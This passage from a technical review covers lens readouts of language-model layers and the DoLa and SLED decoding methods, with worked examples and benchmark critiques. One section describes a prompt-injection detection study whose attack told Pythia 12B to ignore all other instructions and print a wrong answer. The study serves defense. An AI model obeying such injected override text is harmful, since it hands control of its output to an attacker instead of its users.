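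Whether the last layer's wrong answers in these experiments count as errors depends partly on how we define an error. A prompt full of incorrect answers sets a pattern, and training rewards the model for continuing it. The early layers may be more accurate only because they haven't yet detected the pattern.

Earlier layers sometimes do better even without misleading examples, though less reliably. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the logit lens to test Llama-3.1-8B on a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 41% right just after its decision layer but only 32% at the output, a difference of nine questions out of 100. On the three other question sets, its accuracy rose by 14 to 17 percentage points over the remaining layers.

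Curth and colleagues found a larger drop in Phi-4-Reasoning on the longest family chains, from as much as 50% at intermediate layers to 10% at the output. The top token at the output was often a line of underscores, like the blank in a form. They attributed this partly to the prompt format, because the model's later training had prepared it for chat prompts and they gave it plain text. In that case, the model was starting a different kind of reply more than it was replacing the right relation with a wrong one. In almost all their models, the last layers also moved some probability away from family words in general.

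*Darkness Visible* reports that, in ordinary text, the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first at one or more depths for 47% of tokens, but the final output was right for only 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, some earlier readout was right and the output was wrong. Many of these early hits must be luck, since a readout whose guess changes from layer to layer has several chances to be right. Methods that use early layers to improve the output need a rule that doesn't depend on knowing the correct token.

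### Letter counts that models encode but don't report

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes the stronger claim that models compute the correct answer and their last layers then suppress it. The task is to count how often a letter occurs in a word, with answers of 1, 2 or 3. Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters did little better than chance. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers about evenly across the three options.

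The evidence for early encoding comes from linear probes, trained separately for each letter and tested on words they had not seen. At the last token of the word, the probes recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for questions the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between the word and the answer.

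The evidence for late suppression comes from the logit lens. The study took about 100 questions that each model had answered incorrectly and measured the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, its MLP by 8, and the previous layer's MLP by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened it by about 7.5 points, which was nearly all of the effect. Copying states from one prompt to another also suggested that a head in Qwen's last layer worked against the correct answer.

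These results show where the wrong answer gains its lead, but "suppression" may be too strong a word. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the gap must be positive at the end and must open somewhere. It can open because "1" becomes more likely, even if the correct count becomes no less likely. A component that promotes "1" on every question would widen the gap when the answer is 2 and help the model when the answer is 1. Measuring the same components on questions the model got right would show whether they suppress correct answers or promote a default answer.

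The two halves of the finding also rely on different readouts. A probe trained on the correct counts can extract a number that the model has never converted into an answer, whereas the logit lens detects only what already favours a particular output token. So the probes show that the model has the information it needs, but not that the correct count was ever its leading answer. The study calls the problem a failure of "utilization", which fits the evidence better than suppression does.

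### Intermediate languages and scripts

When a model works in a language other than English, intermediate layers often decode to English. Wendler and colleagues reported this in 2024 and concluded that models process other languages through English representations. Later studies found that these intermediate predictions are not always in English. Japanese models alternated between English and Japanese depending on the output language, and in tasks with non-Latin scripts, the intermediate tokens were often the target word spelled in Latin letters.

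Gurgurov and colleagues studied this second effect in transliteration, which changes a word's script but not its language. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the logit lens showed the Latin fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" between layers 20 and 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared. Llama-3.1-8B also produced Latin fragments in its upper layers when converting Malayalam words into Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek. These fragments appeared more often than an earlier study had found when models translated or repeated a word.

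A Latin-script fragment halfway through the network has at least two possible explanations, and the readout would look the same under either. The model might spell the word in Latin letters and then convert it. Or it might represent the word's sound in a form that belongs to no script, and the lens, whose output is limited to tokens, shows the closest Latin one.

The vocabulary could favour Latin fragments. Since Llama-3 has no single tokens for Devanagari characters, "ka" in Latin letters may be its only readable token for the sound. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-2-13B has such tokens and still showed the Latin fragments first. But Latin tokens are much more common in its training text, which could make them a closer match for a sound that the model stores in a script-neutral form.

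Gurgurov and colleagues also ran two experiments that don't depend on the lens. In the first, they took Hindi and Arabic sentences in native script and the same sentences in Latin script, computed the average difference between their hidden states, and added it at every layer. This switched the script of the model's output while largely preserving the meaning. Pushing towards Latin also worked for most other scripts they tried, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. Pushing away from Latin had different results for different languages, with Polish drifting towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic.

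In the second experiment, they copied the outputs of individual attention heads from a Hindi prompt in Devanagari to the same prompt in Latin script. Copying from five heads in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B switched the reply to Devanagari every time when the copying continued throughout the reply, and 36% of the time when it was done only for the first token. Copying from randomly chosen heads did not work. When they tried to switch the reply from Devanagari to Latin script, many heads each contributed a little.

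These experiments show that script is largely separate from meaning and that a few late components can select a non-Latin script. They also suggest that Latin is the default. But both explanations of the Latin fragments predict a late step that sets the script, so neither experiment can distinguish them. A more direct test would swap one Latin syllable for another along the lens's directions and check whether the Devanagari output changed to match, then repeat the swap along directions for the same sounds derived only from non-Latin text. If only the Latin directions changed the output to match, the model would probably be using a Latin spelling as an intermediate step. Until someone runs such a test, an English or Latin token in the middle layers is good evidence of what the model is representing but weak evidence of the language it uses to do so.

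Intermediate layers may predict something other than the model's own output. In some speech models, including PersonaPlex, the middle layers can decode to the user's next word, while the last layers favour the model's own output, usually silence. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* reports that when a user interrupts, the middle layers take about 0.6 seconds to switch to predicting the user. Pushing the hidden state towards its average while listening raised the share of interruptions that the model answered correctly from 28% to 45%. The middle layers' predictions therefore track something that affects how well the model listens, even though the model never outputs them.

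### Detecting prompt injections

If unusual inputs produce unusual trajectories, a monitor could detect those inputs from their trajectories without knowing what each layer does. Belrose and colleagues tried this on prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer.

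For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They fed these values to standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts, so the detectors could not learn the wording of the attack. Their baseline uses the hidden state at the middle layer instead of predictions. It calculates a version of the Mahalanobis distance from normal states, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal states vary little.

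The table shows results for six tasks with one of the two detectors, local outlier factor. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more unusual than a randomly chosen normal prompt, so 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Mahalanobis baseline | Accuracy without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67%, 0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 83%, 49% |
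| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 44%, 25% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 73%, 32% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | F1 of 0.40, 0.06 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 96%, 63% |

The tuned lens and the baseline both detected the attack almost perfectly on the same five of the nine tasks. The tuned lens was clearly better than the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did equally well, and the baseline was clearly better on MC TACO and SciQ. The table also understates how well the logit lens can do, since its score on BoolQ rises from 0.61 to 0.89 with the other detector, an isolation forest.

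For detection alone, a single hidden state is usually at least as good as a trajectory of predictions, and it doesn't require training a lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two, since the hidden state provides many numbers from one layer and the trajectory provides a few from every layer. The experiment tested only one crude form of attack. It also had no control prompts ending in a harmless but equally odd sentence, so the detectors may have responded to any unexpected text at the end of a prompt.

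### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Trajectories may also help to identify wrong answers. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six models answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and exam questions from MMLU. At each layer, they used a lens to calculate the entropy of the prediction and the rank and log-probability of the token the model eventually produced. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they asked each model how confident it was in the answer it had just given. The table shows AUROCs for three of the models.

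| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, logit-lens features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| TriviaQA, stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| MMLU, logit-lens features | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The trajectories were usually far more informative than the model's stated confidence, although on trivia the two were about equal for Llama 3 8B. The accuracy figures are less striking. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia, the classifier was right 77% of the time, compared with 74% for assuming that every answer was correct.

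The tuned lens was no better than the logit lens for predicting correctness in the three models for which Liu and colleagues had a tuned lens. They suggest that rescaling and shifting the hidden states adds no useful information for this task. A classifier can also learn its own correction. For example, if the entropy at layer 10 is always 2 nats too high, a decision tree can learn thresholds that are 2 nats higher.

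The last layer's confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, as Brothers and colleagues found with idioms, so the more important comparison is with that layer alone. In all six models, a classifier that used every layer except the last had a higher AUROC than one that used only the last. The intermediate layers therefore contain information about correctness that the final distribution doesn't, at least in the summary numbers the classifier received. But a classifier that used all the layers relied most on the last layer's entropy and log-probability.

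The classifiers were trained on labelled answers and tested on new questions from the same dataset, so these scores may not carry over to other kinds of question. The classifiers also estimate only whether an answer is wrong. Finding a better answer requires a way to tell from the layers which other token to prefer.

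## Estimating a latent target distribution from the change between layers

One way to find a better answer is to raise the probability of tokens that become more likely between an early layer and the last one. This needs no labels or training. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version that contrasts the last layer with a single early one. *SLED* (2024) uses the changes from all the early layers to estimate a whole target distribution.

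### Subtracting an early prediction

Chuang and colleagues illustrate their idea with the capital of Washington State. Seattle is a plausible word at that point in the sentence, so its probability stays high at every layer. The probability of Olympia, the correct answer, rises in the higher layers, so the change between layers favours Olympia even if Seattle still has the higher final probability.

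To see when such changes happen, they asked the 32-layer LLaMA-7B for the name of the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and the year of the award, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the final layer's prediction and that of every second earlier layer. When the model was about to produce "Wole Soyinka" or "1986", the divergence stayed very high into the upper layers. For function words such as "was", and for words copied from the question, it was already very small by the middle layers. They infer that the upper layers may still be adding facts when the next word depends on one.

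Each time the model generates a token, DoLa decodes a set of candidate early layers and picks the layer $M$ whose distribution has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final one. The reasoning is that a large change after layer $M$ is likely to include knowledge that layer $M$ lacked. DoLa then scores each token by how much its log-probability has risen:

$$s_i = \ln p_i - \ln q_{M,i}$$

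It excludes any token whose final probability $p_i$ is less than a tenth of the top token's, and applies softmax to the remaining scores. The subtraction and the cutoff come from contrastive decoding, a 2022 method by Li and colleagues that subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a larger model's.

Without the cutoff, the method would often choose absurd tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9, far above the scores of most sensible candidates. The cutoff also preserves easy predictions. If the model gives a token 95% at both layers, that token scores zero, but DoLa excludes every other token because none can have more than 5%, which is below the cutoff.

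In the toy example about the capital of British Columbia, the scores are −0.22 for Vancouver, 0.88 for Victoria and −1.02 for "other". All three have final-layer probabilities above the cutoff of 0.051, and softmax turns their scores into probabilities of 22%, 67% and 10%. DoLa picks Victoria, although Vancouver is the most likely answer at both layers. It also gives "other" more probability than the final layer's 7%, even though that option lost almost two-thirds of its probability between the layers. Apart from the cutoff, DoLa's output depends only on how much each token's probability changed.

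Chuang and colleagues divide each model's layers into two to four ranges and use validation data to choose which range supplies the candidate layers for each task. For LLaMA-7B, the ranges are layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the token embedding. Only even-numbered layers are candidates. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the highest range worked best for all four sizes of LLaMA.

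Zhang and colleagues see a flaw in this selection because DoLa did worse with Llama-2-7B when choosing from layers 0 to 31 than when choosing from only the first 16. A larger set of candidates should help if the largest divergence identifies the best layer. The larger set may have hurt because a large divergence can also mark a layer that the lens decodes badly. Jensen-Shannon divergence also changes little once two distributions are far apart, so small, meaningless differences could determine the choice among poorly decoded layers.

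### Treating the layers as steps of gradient descent

SLED avoids choosing a layer by using them all. Its derivation starts from the loss that a more accurate output would reduce. Write $z$ for a vector of logits, $\tau$ for the temperature and $P_{\text{real}}$ for the true next-token distribution, which is unknown when the model generates text. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)\big)$$

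Suppose that only one next token, token $i$, is correct. Then $P_{\text{real}}$ is the one-hot distribution for that token, $e_i$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of token $i$'s probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{z_i}{\tau} + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau) - e_i}{\tau}$$

This gradient is negative for the correct token and positive for all the others. Gradient descent moves against it, raising the correct token's logit and lowering the rest.

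The gradient can be calculated directly if the correct token is known. SLED does the reverse, estimating the gradient and using it to infer the token. Training minimises the same kind of loss at the last layer, so Zhang and colleagues treat the final logits $z_L$ as a better solution than the logits $z_l$ decoded at an early layer, as if the layers in between had performed gradient descent on the loss. If so, the difference $z_l - z_L$ should point roughly along the gradient at $z_l$, and the most likely correct token is the one whose gradient best matches that difference.

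The argument resembles iterative inference, applied to logits instead of hidden states. Belrose and colleagues found that the updates in Pythia 6.9B almost always pointed partly in the direction that reduces the loss, but their cosine similarity with that direction was no larger than 0.05. SLED also requires the change between layers to match the correct token's gradient better than it matches the gradients of the other plausible tokens.

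### Scoring each candidate

For each early layer and each candidate token, SLED calculates the cosine similarity between the logit difference and the gradient that would apply if that token were correct. It replaces negative values with zero:

$$c_{l,i} = \max\big(\cos(z_l - z_L,\; q_l - e_i),\; 0\big)$$

Here $q_l$ is the distribution decoded at layer $l$. The gradient's factor of $1/\tau$ drops out because cosines ignore length.

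In the toy example, subtracting the final logits from the early ones gives (−0.5, −1.6, 0.3). The table compares this vector with the three possible gradients at a temperature of 1.

| If the correct token is | Vancouver entry | Victoria entry | Other entry | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | −0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Victoria | 0.64 | −0.83 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Other | 0.64 | 0.17 | −0.81 | −0.47 |

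SLED squares the positive cosines and divides them by their total, which gives a target distribution for the layer:

$$P^{(l)}_i = \frac{c_{l,i}^2}{\sum_j c_{l,j}^2}$$

Only Victoria has a positive cosine, so it gets all the probability in the toy layer's target. When more than one token has a positive cosine, squaring widens the gaps between their probabilities. Cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 would give probabilities of 80% and 20%, while unsquared values would give 67% and 33%.

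Zhang and colleagues also describe a "hard" version, which gives all the probability to the token with the highest cosine. They prefer the "soft" version because earlier work on distillation and related methods found that soft targets carry more information and are more robust to noise.

Normalising removes information about how good the match was. A cosine of 0.59 is an angle of 54 degrees, a fairly loose match, but the toy target would still be 100% Victoria if the cosine were only 0.01.

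### How the score relates to DoLa's

Writing out the inner product in the cosine reveals a close connection between the two methods. At a temperature of 1,

$$(z_l - z_L)\cdot(q_l - e_i) = \ln\frac{p_i}{q_{l,i}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_l\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right is DoLa's score for the token, and the second is the KL divergence from the early distribution to the final one. The sum is 0.88 + 0.18 = 1.06 for Victoria and −0.22 + 0.18 = −0.04 for Vancouver. The divergence is the same for every token and never negative, so any token that gains probability between the two layers gets a positive score, and so do tokens that lose only a little.

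To turn the inner product into a cosine, SLED divides it by the lengths of the two vectors. The length of the logit difference is the same for every token, but the length of the gradient isn't:

$$\|q_l - e_i\| = \sqrt{1 - 2q_{l,i} + \|q_l\|^2}$$

This length is smaller for tokens that had a high probability at the early layer. In the toy example, it is 0.45 for Vancouver and 1.06 for Victoria. Dividing a positive number by a smaller length gives a larger cosine, so among tokens with positive scores, SLED favours those that had a high probability at the early layer.

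The two methods can therefore disagree. If the toy model's early layer stayed the same but the final logits were 3.0 for Vancouver, 1.8 for Victoria and −2.7 for "other", Victoria's logit would have risen by 1.6 and Vancouver's by 1.5, so DoLa would pick Victoria. SLED's target would give Vancouver 82%, because both cities would have positive scores and Vancouver's gradient is much shorter. In this example, SLED is less prone than DoLa to overturn an answer that led from the start, which helps when that answer is right but hurts when it is popular but wrong.

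### Combining the layers

A model with 32 layers has dozens of such targets, and SLED takes their weighted average. A layer's weight is the sum of its squared positive cosines, divided by the same sum over all early layers:

$$w_l = \frac{\sum_j c_{l,j}^2}{\sum_k \sum_j c_{k,j}^2}$$

The weights cancel the normalisation within each layer, so the final estimate is simply each token's squared scores added up over the layers and divided by the grand total:

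$$P_{\text{latent},i} = \sum_l w_l\,P^{(l)}_i = \frac{\sum_l c_{l,i}^2}{\sum_l \sum_j c_{l,j}^2}$$

This weighting doesn't depend on training or on knowing which layers tend to be right. A layer gets more weight when its change towards the final logits looks more like a gradient for one or more of the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem in which Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. Llama-2-7B-Chat calculates the overtime as 5 × 10 = 50, leaving out the higher rate. After "5 x 10", the final layer's top token is "=". The targets for layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26 all rank "x" first, which would continue the calculation with "1.2", and only the target for layer 31 ranks "=" first. SLED gives layer 31 a lower weight, and with SLED the model reaches the correct total of $460. In this example, only the final layer's top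 two tokens were candidates at each step, so "x" must already have ranked second.

The weighting can favor a layer that contains no information about which answer is correct. In some models, such as BLOOM, the logit lens often returns the word that the model has just read. Suppose a second toy layer does this, with logits of 0 for Vancouver, 0 for Victoria and 6 for "other", which includes that word. Both cities gain much probability by the final layer, so both get high cosines, 0.86 and 0.84. The second layer's target is split almost evenly between the cities, but this layer gets 81% of the weight, compared with 19% for the original early layer. Victoria's share of the combined target falls from 100% to 59%.

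This result follows from the formula for the inner product. When a layer gives high probability to a token that the final layer considers unlikely, the KL divergence between their distributions is large, and it raises every plausible token's score by the same amount. The differences between those scores then matter relatively little. SLED may therefore work less well on models whose early layers the logit lens decodes poorly.

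### Moving the final logits

SLED doesn't output $P_{\text{latent}}$ itself. It takes a single gradient step on the final logits to bring the output distribution closer to the target:

$$\tilde z_{L,i} = z_{L,i} - \frac{\alpha}{\tau}\big(p_i - P_{\text{latent},i}\big)$$

The evolution rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With a temperature and rate of 1, the toy model's final logits change from (2.0, 1.8, 0) to about (1.49, 2.38, −0.07). Victoria's probability rises from 42% to 67%, and Vancouver's falls from 51% to 27%.

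Zhang and colleagues keep the original logits as the starting point because training fitted them directly to real text. Each $p_i - P_{\text{latent},i}$ lies between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 the step can't move any logit by more than $\alpha$.

The evolution rate therefore determines how confident a mistake SLED can correct. In the most favourable case, two tokens share all the probability and the target gives 100% to the right one. A rate of 0.5 can then correct a mistake only if the model's odds for the wrong token are below about 2 to 1. The limit rises to about 5 to 1 at a rate of 1, 50 to 1 at a rate of 2 and 400 to 1 at a rate of 3. These limits are lower if the target gives the right token less than 100%. A high rate also makes it easier for a bad target to replace a correct answer.

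SLED applies the procedure only to the $k$ tokens with the highest final logits, and sets the other logits to a very low value such as −1000 so that the model can't choose them. Zhang and colleagues call $k$ the evolution scale. They use this limit to save computation, because calculating each token's cosine separately over the whole vocabulary takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the vocabulary size. However, the inner products and lengths given above share most of their terms, so a program can calculate those terms once per layer and then needs only a few operations for each token.

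A better reason for the limit is that it reduces noise. If 15,000 irrelevant tokens each had a cosine of 0.005, their squared cosines would add up to 0.375, more than the 0.35 for "Victoria", whose cosine is 0.59. Without the limit, such tokens could together make up more than half of the target.

The paper's code gives settings for Llama-2-7B on four benchmarks. Two of these are FACTOR, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to true completions of a passage than to false ones, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

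| Task | Evolution rate | Evolution scale |
|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | 2 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 2.5 | 75 |
| StrategyQA | 1.75 | 5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 2 | 10 |

For open-ended text, Zhang and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.5 and 3 and a scale of 5, 10 or 20, and suggest a mild penalty on repeated tokens. The method needs no training, but users must choose these settings, and the best values vary with the task.

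### Averages of predictions and averages of targets

The published SLED algorithm averages the targets that it derives from the changes between layers. In their article for Google, Rashtchian and Juan explain that SLED applies the model's output matrix to the early states to get an estimate of the next token from each layer. They also call SLED a weighted average of the layers' distributions, so a reader could easily conclude that it averages these estimates instead of the targets.

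The two averages can favour different tokens. The toy model's early layer gives Vancouver 64%, but its target gives Victoria 100%. The table shows results for equal-weight averaging of the two layers' predictions and for the methods that use the change between them.

| | Vancouver | Victoria | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Average of the two layers' predictions | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
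| DoLa | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| SLED at a rate of 1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Averaging moves the output back towards the early prediction, while DoLa and SLED push it further in the direction it was already moving.

The difference also matters for the article's other example, a purchase of six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. A typical model writes "6 x 10 = 60" and leaves out the discount. Rashtchian and Juan report that many intermediate layers "predict" another "x" after "6 x 10", which would let the model apply the discount by continuing with 0.9. If "predict" means that "x" is those layers' top token, averaging their predictions could correct the error. But if it means that "x" is the top token in those layers' targets, as in the similar problem about Eliza's overtime, the layers themselves might still rank "=" first.

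When the early layers give an answer a high probability and the later layers give it a lower one, the average raises that answer's probability relative to the final output. SLED tends to reduce it, because the answer became less likely between the layers.

### A constant that changes a layer's weight

Adding the same number to all of a layer's logits changes neither its predictions nor its target in SLED. The entries of $q_l - e_i$ sum to zero, so the constant contributes nothing to the inner product. It does change the length of $z_l - z_L$, which scales every cosine for that layer by the same factor.

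Adding 10 to the toy model's early logits changes the difference to (9.5, 8.4, 10.3). Its length increases from 1.70 to 16.3, and Victoria's cosine falls from 0.59 to 0.06. All the cosines shrink by the same factor, so the tokens keep their order and the layer's target is still 100% Victoria. But its squared score, which affects the layer's weight, is 92 times smaller.

This makes no difference with a single early layer, but it can reverse the result with two. Suppose a second early layer has logits of 0.4 for Vancouver, 1.2 for Victoria and 0.2 for "other". Vancouver gains the most between that layer and the last, so the layer's target is 100% Vancouver, with a squared score of 0.31. Combining this with the first layer's 0.35 gives an overall target of 53% Victoria and 47% Vancouver. Adding 10 to each of the first layer's logits changes the overall target to 99% Vancouver, even though neither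 layer's predictions change.

The loss ignores such constants, so training doesn't directly push the average logit to be the same at every depth. How much the averages differ probably depends on the model and on whether the readout includes the final normalisation. A simple remedy is to subtract each layer's mean logit before calculating the cosine, as in other comparisons of logits. This would raise Victoria's cosine in the toy example from 0.59 to 0.74. The published algorithm doesn't include this step.

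Adding a constant leaves the layer's target unchanged only if the cosine covers the whole vocabulary or the program rescales the top $k$ probabilities to sum to one. If the program cuts both vectors to $k$ entries without rescaling, the remaining entries of $q_l - e_i$ no longer sum to zero, so adding a constant can also change the order of the tokens.

### Evidence that the change points towards the truth

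SLED depends on the final layer being closer to the truth than the early layers. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 200 true claims from FACTOR and decoded every layer of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models. In all three, the KL divergence from the true next token was lower at the final layer than at any earlier one.

This result is unsurprising, because training fits the unembedding only to the final states, so the logit lens should do worse on any other layer. But Belrose and colleagues found that perplexity also falls steadily with depth when a tuned lens decodes the layers, so the general claim doesn't rest on the logit lens alone. Both results are averages over ordinary or true text, in which many tokens are easy to predict, whereas SLED needs the premise to hold for the tokens that the model would otherwise get wrong.

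As a second check, Zhang and colleagues calculated the true gradient at early layers, using the actual next token in FACTOR's text, and compared its direction with that of the logit difference. They collected 10,000 pairs from different tokens and layers for each of six chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families. The cosine similarity was positive for most pairs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two directions are close.

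The signs of these cosines add little to the first check. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the logits, so any move that ends at a lower loss must start in a direction that reduces the loss. The cosine is therefore always positive when the final layer gives the correct token a higher probability than the early layer does. In the toy example, Victoria's loss falls from 1.75 to 0.87, so its cosine must be positive.

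The sizes of the cosines are more informative, but a positive cosine can still be small, and a wrong token that gains probability also has a positive cosine. A more direct test would count how often the correct token has the highest cosine of all candidates, especially at positions where the model's top prediction is wrong.

Earlier findings suggest when the premise is likely to fail. Halawi and colleagues found that models given incorrect worked examples become less accurate in their later layers. In the letter-counting experiments, the last layers widened the wrong answer's lead over the correct one. In such cases, the change between layers is towards the wrong answer, so DoLa and SLED would both tend to reinforce it. These methods are better suited to mistakes like the one in the toy example, where the correct answer is gaining on the wrong one but has not overtaken it by the final layer.

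### Extending the trend past the last layer

The logit difference is itself an estimate of a gradient, so SLED could in principle apply it directly to the final logits without estimating a target:

$$z_L - \alpha(z_l - z_L) = z_L + \alpha(z_L - z_l)$$

This amounts to drawing a straight line through each token's logits at the two layers and extending it past the last layer. In the toy example, a rate of 1 gives logits of 2.5 for Vancouver, 3.4 for Victoria and −0.3 for "other", and a probability of 70% for Victoria. Victoria overtakes Vancouver once the lines extend about a fifth of the distance between the two layers.

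Zhang and colleagues decided against this because raw logit differences have no upper limit, so a large change in one layer could outweigh the original output. They also tried shrinking the differences to between −1 and 1 and averaging them over the layers, but this did worse than SLED on most of their measures.

Other methods follow the trend across layers more directly. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) object that contrastive methods often assume the final layer is the most reliable and choose the early layer by comparing it with the final one. They extrapolate the probabilities of critical tokens beyond the last layer, and use the entropy of each early layer's own prediction to choose which one to subtract. In *DeLTa*, He, Takase and colleagues (2025) fit a linear regression to the logits across layers,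 from lower to higher, and use the result to adjust the next-token probabilities.

A regression over many layers is less sensitive to a single badly decoded layer than a line through two points. Extrapolating also allows for the possibility that the model runs out of layers before the logits reach their target. But it assumes that the logits are moving towards the correct answer, and if the correct token's logit has been falling over the last layers, extrapolating will lower it further.

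## Whether the estimated target is closer to the truth

Nobody knows the true next-token distribution for ordinary text, so researchers test DoLa and SLED by whether they help models answer questions correctly. The published gains are large, but they come partly from how the benchmarks score answers. Independent tests of DoLa on newer models have mostly not reproduced its gains.

### How the benchmarks score an answer

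In the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, each listed answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the one right answer gets the highest score, and MC2 is the share of probability that goes to the true answers combined. In the open-ended form, a judge model labels each written answer as truthful or not and as informative or not. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. FACTOR offers four completions for each passage, one of them true, so guessing scores 25%. StrategyQA and GSM8K require the model to write out its reasoning.

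### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first LLaMA models. The table shows percentages for the smallest and the largest.

| | LLaMA-7B | With DoLa | LLaMA-65B | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 25.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 40.6 | 63.8 | 46.9 | 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 26.9 | 40.8 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| FACTOR (news) | 58.3 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
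| StrategyQA | 60.1 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 | 10.5 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

The DoLa paper also compares DoLa with inference-time intervention, which edits hidden states using a classifier trained on TruthfulQA. That method scored 43.5% on open-ended questions with LLaMA-7B, slightly above DoLa, but it needs labelled answers to train the classifier.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared SLED with DoLa and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. They used models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral families, all now old. The table shows the results for two Llama 2 base models.

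| | 7B, greedy | DoLa | SLED | 13B, greedy | DoLa | SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 33.7 | 29.3 | 34.2 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 24.0 | 32.3 | 52.9 | 23.3 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| FACTOR (Wikipedia) | 58.2 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 57.1 | 70.8 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 66.8 |
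| GSM8K | 14.0 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 28.7 | 18.9 | 29.1 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" matches SLED's lead over DoLa on open-ended questions with the 7B base model. With the 13B model, the lead is 3 points. On GSM8K, SLED's gains over greedy decoding across the six Llama 2 models range from 0.1 to 1.1 points. The smallest gain, for the 13B chat model, is one more problem solved out of 1,319.

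DoLa's scores in this comparison are probably too low. Zhang and colleagues let it choose from all the early layers, whereas its developers normally restrict the choice. With a narrower set of layers, DoLa's GSM8K score with the 13B base model rose from 18.9% to 28.8%, which is almost the same as SLED's. The paper's main results also list the same DoLa scores on StrategyQA and GSM8K for the 70B chat model as for the 13B chat model. This looks like a copying error, because an appendix has much higher scores for the 70B model.

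Fewer refusals explain some of the open-ended gains. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa cut the share of "I have no comment" answers from 38% to 8%, and the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 32% to 49%. But among the questions the model tried to answer, that share hardly changed, from 51% to 53%. In other models, the share also rose among attempted questions, from 28% to 41% with DoLa on LLaMA-7B and from 26% to 53% with SLED on the 7B Llama 2 base model.

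### Longer answers and missing softmax

DoLa's multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA have a more serious problem. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token normally lowers an answer's total or leaves it unchanged. However, DoLa's evaluation added up the differences between layers without first applying softmax. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that these differences were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals. In several TruthfulQA questions, the right answer is the longest.

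To measure the effect, they left out DoLa, shifted the model's final logits to be positive, added a constant of 20, and again skipped the softmax. The table shows the MC2 scores.

| | Ordinary scoring | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Added constant, no DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
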